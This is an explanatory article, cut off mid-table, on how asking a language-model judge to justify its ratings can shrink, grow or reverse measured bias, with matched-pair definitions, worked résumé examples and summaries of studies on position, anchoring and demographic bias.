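# How asking a language model to justify its ratings can change or reverse its measured bias

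## What it means for a bias to change when reasons are requested

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to write, and also to rate things such as chatbot answers, summaries, code and job applications. Researchers call using a model to rate things "LLM-as-a-judge", and a model used this way is a judge.

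Language models used as judges have biases, much as human examiners do. A judge may give a higher mark to the longer of two equally good answers, to the answer that came first, or to applicants with a certain kind of name. The apparent size of such a bias depends partly on what else the model has to write. Asking a judge to give reasons as well as a number may increase, reduce or reverse the bias.

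### The early case for explanations

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set out to study the use of language models as judges systematically. On one set of chatbot answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The researchers named two benefits of such a judge, scalability and explainability. By explainability they meant that the judge gives an explanation with its score, so that people can interpret the result. Their standard prompts all asked for a short explanation before the verdict or the score from 1 to 10.

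The same work shows that GPT-4's explanations can sound reasonable even when the order of the answers affects its choice. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first, which it described as more detailed and covering more topics. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred the other answer and gave it nearly the same praise. Neither explanation mentioned the order. GPT-4's explanations can also persuade people. When human voters had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

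These results are from 2023, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. But there are still no standards for designing an LLM judge, and researchers typically pick the prompt, rating scale and model by intuition, according to Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They also cite a survey of papers on text generation, in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement. Some published ratings therefore come from judges that were asked to justify their ratings and some from judges that were not, so a reader comparing them needs to know how asking for reasons affects the ratings.

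### The elicitation formats

An elicitation format is the way an evaluator asks for a judgement. Score-first and reasons-first answers both count as justified scores, because the model must give reasons as well as a number.

| Format | What the model writes, in order | Can the written reasons influence the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | The score alone | There are no reasons |
| Score-first | The score, then the reasons | No |
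| Reasons-first | The reasons, then the score | Yes |
| Later justification | The score; then, after a second request, the reasons | No, unless the model may revise the score |
| Native reasoning | Thinking text that nobody requested as a justification, then the answer | The thinking text can |

The last column follows from how these models produce text. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it, so reasons written after a score cannot affect that score.

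An early experiment suggests that asking a model to explain its score can change the score even when the explanation comes afterward. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had a 2023 version of ChatGPT rate summaries of news articles in several formats and compared its ratings with human ones. For coherence, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.34 for direct scores, 0.56 for score-first and 0.64 for reasons-first. For relevance, score-first had a higher correlation than reasons-first (0.51 versus 0.44). Chiang and Lee point out that a score-first answer cut off right after the number looks exactly like a direct score. The explanation cannot have caused the difference between these two formats, because the model writes it after the score, but the instruction to explain can, because it comes before the score in the prompt. An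 experimenter who runs all three formats can therefore separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the written reasons.

Comparing a judge's bias with and without requested reasons is reliable only to the extent that the rest of the prompt stays the same. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses two closely matched prompts. Both ask for a small data record with one field for the verdict and one for an explanation. In the first, the judge must leave the explanation field empty, and in the second, it fills in that field after the verdict.

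Of the formats, justifying a score after it has been given is the furthest removed from how the score was produced. In one test, *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) gave a model an item and a rating that a human had already assigned, and asked it to write possible explanations for that rating. A model that explains its own earlier score is in a similar position, because the score is fixed before it writes the explanation.

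Even when a model is asked only for a score, it may use native reasoning, which is thinking it does before it answers. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set various ceilings on how much several models could think and recorded how much they actually thought. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer without thinking, but DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 tokens of thinking per call even with the ceiling at zero. When either of those two models shows the user a single digit, it has already written a long text to reach it. Any claim about "direct" scores therefore needs to state whether native reasoning was on.

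An evaluator can also get a verdict without letting the judge write anything, by reading which verdict the model rates as the more probable first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and that a forced reading on those pairs returned whichever response came first. Across the 924 such pairs, swapping the two responses flipped the forced reading 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. The judges' accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. So a large bias in the direct format may come from how the evaluator extracted the verdict, and checking accuracy alone would probably miss it.

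### Measured bias and the justification shift

Measuring a bias requires items that deserve the same score. A matched pair is two items that are identical except for one detail that should not matter, such as a name or an author label. Researchers used this idea before language models existed, in correspondence audits. They send employers résumés that are equivalent in every job-relevant respect but differ in a signal of some trait, such as race, and then compare how employers treat them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes these audits as the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is part of the design. Large audits become cheap when the screener is a language model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively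 Black name and the other with a distinctively White one.

The same logic applies to ratings of text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) formally defines a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same when someone changes the surface of an answer but not its factual content or logical structure.

Call the two members of each pair A and B. The measured bias in a format *f* is

b(*f*) = mean score of the A items − mean score of the B items,

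where both means come from that format. A positive value means that the judge favours A. Which member gets the letter A is arbitrary, but the choice has to stay the same across formats, or the signs lose their meaning. The justification shift is then

shift = b(justified) − b(direct).

For example, a model might rate two groups of résumés, A and B, that differ only in the name, using a ten-point scale. With direct scores, A averages 7.0 and B averages 6.8, so the measured bias (A minus B) is +0.2. With justified scores, the averages are 6.8 and 7.2, so the measured bias is −0.4. The shift is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. Asking for reasons lowered A's average by 0.2 and raised B's by 0.4, which gives the same shift, −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6.

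The second route shows that the shift is useful because it cancels out a general change in severity. Suppose the request had only made the judge harsher, lowering both groups' scores by a full point, to 6.0 and 5.8. The measured bias would still be +0.2, and the shift would be zero.

A negative shift can mean that the judge became less biased or more biased. In the example, a shift of −0.6 moved the bias from +0.2 to −0.4, doubling its size and reversing its direction. If the direct bias had been +0.8, the same shift would have reduced it to +0.2. A study therefore has to report both measured biases, not just the shift.

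Other work uses the word "bias" for different quantities. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it as the average of the judge's score minus the human score, and they found that changing the rating scale alone could move this by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. A judge that overrates everybody by half a point is biased under their definition but not under the matched-pair definition. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, count any change in the same item's score when the scoring prompt changes. When they listed the marking criteria from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed its score on about 24% of the items in one benchmark. This is evidence that scores are fragile, but it does not show whether one group gained on another.

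### Four patterns

Leaving aside the case where nothing changes, a measured bias can respond to a request for reasons in four ways:

| Pattern | b(direct) | b(justified) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias shrinks | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| The bias grows | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| A bias appears where there was none | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| The bias reverses | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Studies have found that reasoning before answering can weaken a model's bias or strengthen it. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), a loaded word such as "more" or "less" in a comparison question pulled models towards a wrong answer. Free-form reasoning before the answer cut these errors sharply compared with short answers, but less so when the model had to fit its reasoning into a rigid data format. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), when models compared two options side by side, reasoning before the answer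 strengthened their preferences between social groups. It also made those preferences more consistent across different wordings of the prompt, which matters because people often take consistency as a sign of quality.

Whether bias rises or falls can also depend on the model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models that screened résumés, asking for a rationale tended to increase bias on average, but it reduced bias in some models.

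Reversal is the rarest finding. The clearest sign change, reported in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), involves position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list. The small model Qwen 3 8B had an estimated position bias of 0.305 when it gave no reasons and −1.141 when it explained its reasoning before choosing. In three other small models the bias kept its sign and grew, in one of them from 0.172 to 2.628. The Qwen result shows that a reversal can happen, but a single model's reversal on list order gives little reason to expect one in ratings of people.

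Small reversals also deserve suspicion, because a move from +0.05 to −0.05 satisfies the definition but can come from ordinary noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the same judge three times with the same instructions, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and on average 21.2% of the outcomes differed between two runs.

Kraishan uses "reversed" in a second sense. The study tested whether models make classic errors of human judgement, and it calls a bias reversed when the model leans the opposite way from people. On the framing effect, where people respond to whether a choice is presented as a gain or a loss, all seven models leaned against the human direction, including the non-reasoning ones. This reversal is relative to humans, so it doesn't show that a bias changed between formats. Kraishan found no reliable difference in the size of the biases between reasoning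 models and their non-reasoning counterparts, but *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning models stayed more consistent under a set of bias tests. Kraishan tested managerial decisions and the other study tested the judging of answers, which may explain the disagreement.

### Changed scores and contradictory reasons

A judge can give different scores in different formats. It can also give a score that contradicts the reasons in the same answer. These two observations are easy to confuse.

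The first takes at least two runs to see, and Yorke offers a large example. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, once giving its reasoning before the verdict and once giving only the verdict label. The outcome changed for 41.6% of prompts, about twice the rate when the reasons-first setup was rerun unchanged. Most of these changes were from a winner to a tie in the label-only setup (31.4% of prompts), and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The label-only prompt also dropped other instructions, including one telling the judge to write its own answer first, so the missing reasons may not account for the whole change.

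Individual answers can change while the average barely moves. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) asked a model that reads images multiple-choice questions about salary and education, once requesting only a letter and once requesting a letter followed by a short rationale. Between 14% and 18% of the answers changed, but the average choice moved by less than 0.15 of a step on the list of options.

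The second observation can be made by reading a single answer. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) required eight models to give both a choice and a rationale about stereotypes, and the two disagreed in 34.2% of 7,959 responses.

Bias can shift between formats without the judge's reasons contradicting its scores, and the shift can be zero when they do. In the résumé example, every justified score could come with reasons that fit it, with faint praise beside the 6.8s and warm praise beside the 7.2s, and the shift would still be −0.6. The judge could also give 7.0 and 6.8 in both formats but write more warmly about the B résumés, which it marks lower. Its reasons would then contradict its scores, but the shift would be zero. Only an answer that contains reasons can have such a contradiction, so finding one does not show what the judge would have scored without them.

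## How writing reasons first can change a score

A language model writes one token at a time, so it matters whether a judge writes its score or its reasons first. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and adds one of them to the text. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token; otherwise, it draws one at random according to the probabilities.

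### One draw or two

A judge that returns a direct score writes the number straight away. In the earlier example, it might write "7" every time for résumé A, and "7" 80% of the time and "6" the other 20% for résumé B, which gives the averages of 7.0 and 6.8. Each score is a draw from p(score | item), the probability of each possible score given the item.

A reasons-first judge makes two draws. It first draws some reasons, *r*, from p(*r* | item). By the time it reaches the score, those reasons are part of the text it is continuing, so it draws the score from p(score | item, *r*). Over many runs, the probability of a given score is

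p(score | item) = Σ p(*r* | item) × p(score | item, *r*),

where the sum runs over all the reasons that the judge might write. This total need not match the direct judge's p(score | item). The prompt is different, and the direct judge had no reasons to read before it wrote the number.

A bias can change sign between the two formats. Suppose that the judge writes only two kinds of reasons about a résumé. "Strengths" reasons dwell on what the candidate has done and lead to an 8. "Gaps" reasons dwell on what is missing and lead to a 6. Both scores are the same for A and B. But the judge writes "gaps" reasons for A 60% of the time and for B only 40% of the time. The justified averages are

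A: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

B: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2

The measured bias is −0.4, although the direct scores favoured A by 0.2.

Given the same reasons, this judge scores the two résumés the same way. All of the justified bias therefore comes from how often it writes each kind of reason. The size of the bias is the difference in frequency (20 percentage points) times the distance between the two scores (2 points), or 0.4 points. A name could also affect the second draw, the score itself, for instance if the same "gaps" reasons led to a 6 for A and a 6.5 for B. Together, the two draws can produce any of the four patterns described earlier.

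The reasons in this example always fit the score, which is partly why it is hard to tell from a justification what caused a score.

Greedy decoding can make such a bias much larger. If the first few words determine which kind of reasons follow, a greedy judge always picks the more likely opening. It therefore always writes "gaps" reasons for A and "strengths" reasons for B. The scores are then 6 and 8, and the measured bias is −2.0, even though the model's underlying tendencies are still 60% and 40%.

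### Reasons that come after the score

A score-first judge draws the score from p(score | item) and then the reasons from p(*r* | item, score). As in Chiang and Lee's experiment, only the instruction to explain can make its scores differ from direct ones. The justification shift for a reasons-first judge therefore splits into two parts:

b(reasons-first) − b(direct) = [b(score-first) − b(direct)] + [b(reasons-first) − b(score-first)].

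If the score-first bias in the résumé example were +0.1, the instruction would account for −0.1 of the total −0.6 shift, and writing the reasons first would account for the other −0.5. These two effects are harder to separate in a model with native reasoning, because it can draft its explanation in the thinking text before it writes the score, even when the visible answer puts the score first.

Reasons written after a score also reflect only the score the judge happened to write, not the probability it gave to other scores (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*). When the direct judge writes "7" for résumé B, its explanation justifies the 7 and doesn't reflect the 20% chance of a 6. Wang and colleagues suggest generating several explanations, each following a different possible score.

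Sometimes the request for reasons comes in a second message, after the judge has given a score. If that score is final, the measured bias is the same as it would be without asking for reasons. If the judge may revise the score, its first answer is part of the text it works from and may act as an anchor. In psychology, anchoring means that a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it, even when the number is uninformative.

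Suppose the revised score is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the first score and 1 − *w* on the score that a fresh reasons-first run would have given. In the résumé example, the measured bias is 0.2*w* − 0.4(1 − *w*). With *w* = 0.9, it is +0.14, so the reversal doesn't appear. With *w* = 2/3, it is zero, so the judge looks unbiased even though it is biased in both other formats.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing an LLM judge an earlier score changes the score it gives. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In the anchored condition, it also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and reported a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. A third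 condition mentioned the revision but no score. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and randomness setting, or 192,000 in total, and 185,271 returned a usable score.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the anchored condition than in the baseline, with 95% intervals for the change entirely below zero. The average change was −0.706 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and −0.411 for GPT-4.1. For Llama 3.1 8B it was −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude's drop reduced the share of its scores at or above the pass mark of 4 by 22 percentage points.

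It is less clear that the number itself caused the shift. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave "5" a probability of 0.926 in the baseline. With a prior score in the prompt, nearly all the probability moved to "4", and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The shift seems more likely to have come from the statement that the text had failed before than from the particular number. On a summarization task, though, GPT-4.1's scores did rise with the prior score.

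Kapetanovic and colleagues used the summarization task to test whether step-by-step reasoning helps. All their prompts already asked for a rationale along with the score. When they also told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring, the effect of the anchored prompt grew from −0.429 to −0.633. The added reasoning raised the baseline average from 4.245 to 4.458 but barely changed the anchored average, which went from 3.817 to 3.825. This result comes from one model and one text.

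An earlier verdict can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. The same researchers had GPT-4.1 re-examine 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included the label along with the other revision details.

A judge explaining its own score differs somewhat from a judge given a random number as an anchor. Its first score was a response to the item, and the judge is now responding to a new request for reasons, which the anchored prompts included only as part of a fresh evaluation. The experiment makes anchoring after a later request plausible, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

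### Explanations narrow the spread of scores

The résumé example assumes that writing reasons commits the judge to a score. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by looking at the probabilities behind the printed scores. They used four judges from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o and three small open models) and prompted each with and without an instruction to explain briefly before judging. The judges rated answers from 1 to 9, scored two answers together or named the better of two. The answers came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and from MT-Bench. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges all agreed.

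Explanations narrowed the distribution of judgements in all 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. When GPT-4o rated single answers on RewardBench, explanations reduced the standard deviation from 10.3% to 3.9% of the scale's length. They attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning, which removes its initial uncertainty. The idea that reasoning amplifies a judge's confidence comes up again with ratings of job applicants.

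A narrow spread here does not mean that the judge would give the same score if run again. The researchers generated the explanations greedily, so they measured the spread after one particular explanation. The total variance of a reasons-first score is the average variance once the reasons are fixed, plus the variance between the average scores that different reasons lead to. In the résumé example, the first part is zero because "gaps" always leads to 6 and "strengths" to 8. The second part is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2² = 0.96 for résumé A, so the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of almost a full point, even though it doesn't vary at all once the reasons are written.

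Printed scores can also hide a bias in the direct format. Suppose a judge gives "7" a probability of 0.9 for one résumé and 0.6 for another, with the rest on "6". Under greedy decoding it prints 7 for both, so the measured bias is zero. But the probability-weighted averages are 6.9 and 6.6, a bias of 0.3. If writing reasons first then lowers one of the printed scores to 6, the judge will seem to have had no bias without them.

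Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this loss of information is common. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs. In those tied pairs, comparing the averages picked the better answer with 72% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The loss of spread often lowered accuracy. When the judges gave scores and the researchers compared probability-weighted averages, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 72.7% to 79.3% on RewardBench when it rated answers one at a time. But small judges mostly needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers. Without it, Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The researchers tried only one prompt design for each setting and did not average over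 several explanations, so a better prompt might have improved the results. Accuracy also doesn't show which way a judge leans when it is wrong.

Their results on position bias are more relevant to the question. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how much the judgement changed, using both the average absolute difference and the average squared difference. The second gives more weight to large changes. If swapping the order shifts the judge's preference by 0.1 in every pair, on a scale from 0 to 1, the absolute measure is 0.1 and the squared measure is 0.01. If the swap instead changes nothing in nine pairs out of ten and completely reverses the preference in the tenth, both measures are 0.1.

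GPT-4o showed a similar contrast when it chose the better of two RewardBench answers. The absolute measure was 0.087 without an explanation and 0.086 with one, while the squared measure rose from 0.037 to 0.083. The squared measure was higher with explanations in all 20 comparisons across the two models and two benchmarks. Explaining first seems to replace many small order effects with fewer but complete reversals, as expected from the greedy version of the résumé example.

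Both measures ignore direction, so a judge that prefers the first answer and one that prefers the second can get the same figure. Only an experiment with longer lists shows the direction of the bias. GPT-4o ranked six or seven answers, either directly or after writing a verdict on every pair, and tended to favour earlier answers in both formats. On the seven-answer lists, the correlation between an answer's position and its rank was 0.118 for direct rankings and 0.092 when the pairwise verdicts came first. The bias shrank slightly but did not reverse, and the rankings became less accurate. Because the model wrote verdicts without reasons, this is only indirect evidence about the effect of writing reasons first.

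### Consistency with and without explanations

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared verdicts given with and without explanations on a larger scale. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, so a full run produces 19,500 verdicts. The six answers to each question come from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

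SAGE needs no human ratings because it only checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. One measure is the share of pairs in which swapping the order of the two answers changes which one the judge prefers. Another is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to rank the six answers consistently. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 judged the answers twice, first explaining each verdict before giving it, then giving verdicts without explanation. The table shows the percentage of pairs with inconsistent verdicts for six of these models.

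| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On the easy questions, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without explanations. On the hard ones, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. The large changes exceed random variation between runs. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B ten times, its inconsistency rate varied by about a quarter of a percentage point, but dropping the explanation raised it by more than 23 points on the hard questions. Qwen3-4B's change of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful.

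Feng and colleagues attribute the results on the hard questions to ability, arguing that weaker judges need to explain their verdicts and some of the best do not. The figures fit this explanation only loosely. DeepSeek-V3, their example of a top judge, was among the least consistent of the thirteen on these questions when it explained its verdicts. GPT-4o mini was even less consistent and also improved without explanations, while the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Some judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also built to reason before they answer, so they may still write out long reasoning before giving a verdict without an explanation.

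Writing more before the verdict doesn't always make a model more consistent either. The researchers also had several copies of the same model debate the answers before judging. Compared with verdicts given without explanation, debate raised Qwen3-4B's inconsistency on the hard questions from 38.6% to 65.1% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 64.9% to 51.8%.

Explanations made verdicts more consistent for most judges on SAGE's easy questions, but Wang and colleagues found more extreme position bias with explanations. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose a judge gives whichever answer comes first a 55% chance of being better. If it prints the likelier verdict, that verdict reverses when the answers swap places, and SAGE counts the pair as inconsistent. Yet the probability it assigns to each answer has changed by only 0.1. A judge that doesn't explain its verdicts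 and has many such weak preferences will therefore do badly when measured by its verdicts but well when measured by its probabilities.

Neither of SAGE's measures shows which way a judge is biased. A judge that always picks the first answer is as inconsistent as one that always picks the second, so a bias could reverse between the two formats without changing the figures.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* isolates native reasoning more cleanly. It compares Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, using the same prompt wording, so a request for reasons can't explain any difference. The sampling settings did differ slightly between the two modes. For the bias tests, the researchers used 1,000 RewardBench samples to check how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same after a change that should not matter.

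| Test | The change | Consistent without thinking (%) | Consistent with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The answers swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Bandwagon | A claim that 90% of people prefer one assistant | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Identity | A label such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Diversity | A demographic identity for one assistant | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Distraction | An irrelevant story about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |
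| Verbosity | A longer version of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

The averages are about 85% without thinking and 91% with it. The gain may come largely from better judging and only partly from resistance to bias, because a judge that can work out which answer is right is less likely to rely on a misleading cue. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, thinking raised accuracy from 77% to 96%, and consistency when the answers swapped positions rose from 76% to 96%. On ordinary chat answers, accuracy rose only one point from 95%, and consistency barely changed in any of the tests. In the identity test, consistency fell slightly on ordinary chat answers and by two points on the harder chat questions.

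The diversity test is the closest of these to a matched pair, because only a demographic label changes. But the published figure is the share of verdicts that stayed the same, so it doesn't show which groups gained or lost from the label, or whether thinking changed that.

Both studies also gave the judge fixed criteria. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges shift their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, and had the judge write one marking scheme per question to use for every pair. This cut inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a ready-made marking scheme beat thinking on safety questions, where the non-thinking 4B model reached 95.3% accuracy with the scheme and the thinking model reached 87.7% without it. In the probability account, fixed criteria limit which reasons the judge writes about each item. If a marking scheme made the judge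 in the résumé example write "gaps" reasons equally often for A and B, the justified bias of −0.4 would disappear.

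## Ratings of job applicants and other people

In the probability account, asking for reasons can move a bias in either direction. When the items are people, there is an argument that the bias should shrink, because developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced language. A model can choose one couple over another as tenants without using such language, but it may need prejudiced language to explain a prejudiced choice. A model that gives its reasons first might therefore choose more fairly.

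Benson (2024), in *Are LLMs less racist when they have to explain themselves?*, tested this idea informally. Benson told a model that it was choosing tenants for a private equity fund and had it pick one of two couples, described only as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The model either explained its choice first or gave no explanation. Over 25,652 trials, explaining first lowered the total racial bias by about 8%, and by 28% for one pairing, but the bias rose when a Hispanic couple competed with an Asian or a Black one. The blog post reporting the test does not name the model or give a margin of error. Benson also found that rewording the instructions changed which couples the model chose, so a different prompt might have erased the 8% drop.

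### Hiring decisions by older models

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on models from the same period. The experiment comes from a 2024 master's thesis, and its seven models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are now several generations old.

The researchers took 120 real résumés from 24 industries and changed only the name at the top. One version used 25 typically male and 25 typically female names. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked it to rate how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire the candidate, or say how much to pay. Some prompts also asked for a reason, some told the model to be fair and unbiased, and some did both. Most of the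 models answered about 180,000 queries each.

Without either addition, the models together were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Most of them also recommended paying women less. Asking for a reason did not reliably reduce these biases, but it lowered the hiring rate by 15% in the experiment with gendered names and by 26% in the one with pronouns. The paper does not say whether the reason came before or after the answer, so the instruction alone might have caused the drop.

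A general change in a model's severity cancels out when comparing the scores it gives two groups, but it may not when comparing its yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model hires 57% of the women and 50% of the men, a gap of 7 points. If asking for reasons cuts both rates by 26%, they fall to 42% and 37%, a gap of 5 points. The measured bias shrinks even though women are still 14% more likely than men to be hired.

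This study also makes it hard to tell which way any bias moved. Gerszberg and colleagues define bias as one minus a p-value, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if gender made no difference. A p-value depends on the number of résumés as well as the size of the gap, and it doesn't show which gender gained. For hiring in the pronoun experiment, the p-value for the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 1.0 without reasons to about 10⁻²² with them, so evidence of a gap appeared where there had been none. For the middle-sized Llama 2, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.026, so the evidence of a gap became weaker. The middle-sized model's bias could also have reversed, but these p-values wouldn't show it.

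### Résumés with the names removed

*Small Changes, Big Impact* gives a clearer comparison on newer models. It tests whether removing names from résumés is enough to prevent discrimination. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one plain résumé for each. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with men or women of four ethnic groups. One résumé for a Chinese man, for example, lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs. Each job had 41 résumés, the plain one and five for each of the eight groups, for a total of 4,100.

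These are not strict matched pairs, because several details change at once and some, such as a robotics club for an engineer, could matter for a job. The researchers therefore reran part of the experiment on four models, changing only the list of languages. The version with a Chinese language still did best in all four.

The main experiment tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, each model scored each résumé from 1 to 100. In the other, it compared each résumé with the plain version. The direct prompt asked for only the score or verdict, and the other asked for two or three sentences of reasons first. The researchers used the setting that minimises randomness.

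Because all 41 résumés for a job have the same qualifications, they should all tie for the top score, and each should win half its comparisons with the plain version. The table shows how far the models were from this ideal on average, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Direct | Reasons first | Models that improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: gap between the best and worst groups in how often they get the top score (points) | 6.3 (4.8 to 7.9) | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.9) | 8 / 10 |
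| Scoring: résumés below the top score (%) | 70 (59 to 80) | 76 (70 to 81) | 9 / 9 |
| Comparison: gap between the best and worst groups in win rate (points) | 6.5 (4.3 to 8.8) | 7.2 (5.2 to 9.4) | 9 / 9 |
| Comparison: distance of the average win rate from 50% (points) | 10 (5 to 16) | 11 (6 to 17) | 6 / 12 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different averages for the comparisons with reasons, 6.8 and 14 points. Either way, all four measures got worse on average, and the paper concludes that asking for explanations tends to amplify bias. The evidence for that is weak, because the models split almost evenly on three of the four measures and the researchers found no consistent direction on any of them. The results better support the paper's more cautious conclusion that asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias and can increase it in some models.

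For each model, the paper reports how far each group's average score was above or below the model's overall average. Chinese men scored above average in all 18 models when no reasons were requested, and in 17 when they were. Averaged over the models, their advantage grew from 0.8% to 1.3% with reasons, or from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points on a score of about 70.

When the judge had to give reasons, Indian men's scores crossed the average in 12 of the 18 models, falling below it in five and rising above it in seven. Most of these changes were small. Among the larger ones, Indian men went from 0.6% above average to 3.4% below in Llama 4 Maverick, and from 0.5% below to 1.4% above in DeepSeek V3.2. In Gemini 3 Pro, Indian men rose from almost exactly average to 6.2% above it, while Malay men fell from 0.3% above to 8.8% below.

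These changes fit the definition of a reversal, but they are weak evidence of one. In all 12 models, the direct scores of Indian men were within 0.8% of the average, so a small change was enough to move them to the other side of it. The paper plots intervals for the group scores but doesn't give their numerical values, and it doesn't test whether any group's score changed between formats. Where the change was large, as in Gemini 3 Pro, it looks more like a new bias than the reversal of an existing one.

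### How thinking separates matched pairs

Average scores for a group don't show whether a particular person would have got a different answer if their sex or race were different. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) examines this by following individual matched pairs. Its main experiment tests the models' native reasoning rather than reasons they were asked to give. Three models answered the same questions with and without thinking: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers turned thinking off by starting the model's answer with an empty thinking section, so that it went straight to its conclusion.

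The models read short descriptions of people and answered yes or no. The descriptions came from three public datasets, with about 5,000 people from each:

- In Adult, the question was whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.
- In COMPAS, it was whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.
- In Credit, it was whether a cardholder would default on the next payment.

Each description had a copy that differed only in the person's sex or, for COMPAS, in whether the defendant was "White" or "Non-White". When run without thinking, R1-Distill often refused to answer the COMPAS question, which left only 1,430 usable pairs for that combination.

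Across all the models and datasets, the 41,404 pairs fell into four categories.

| | Same answer for both people, with thinking | Different answers, with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer for both people, without thinking** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
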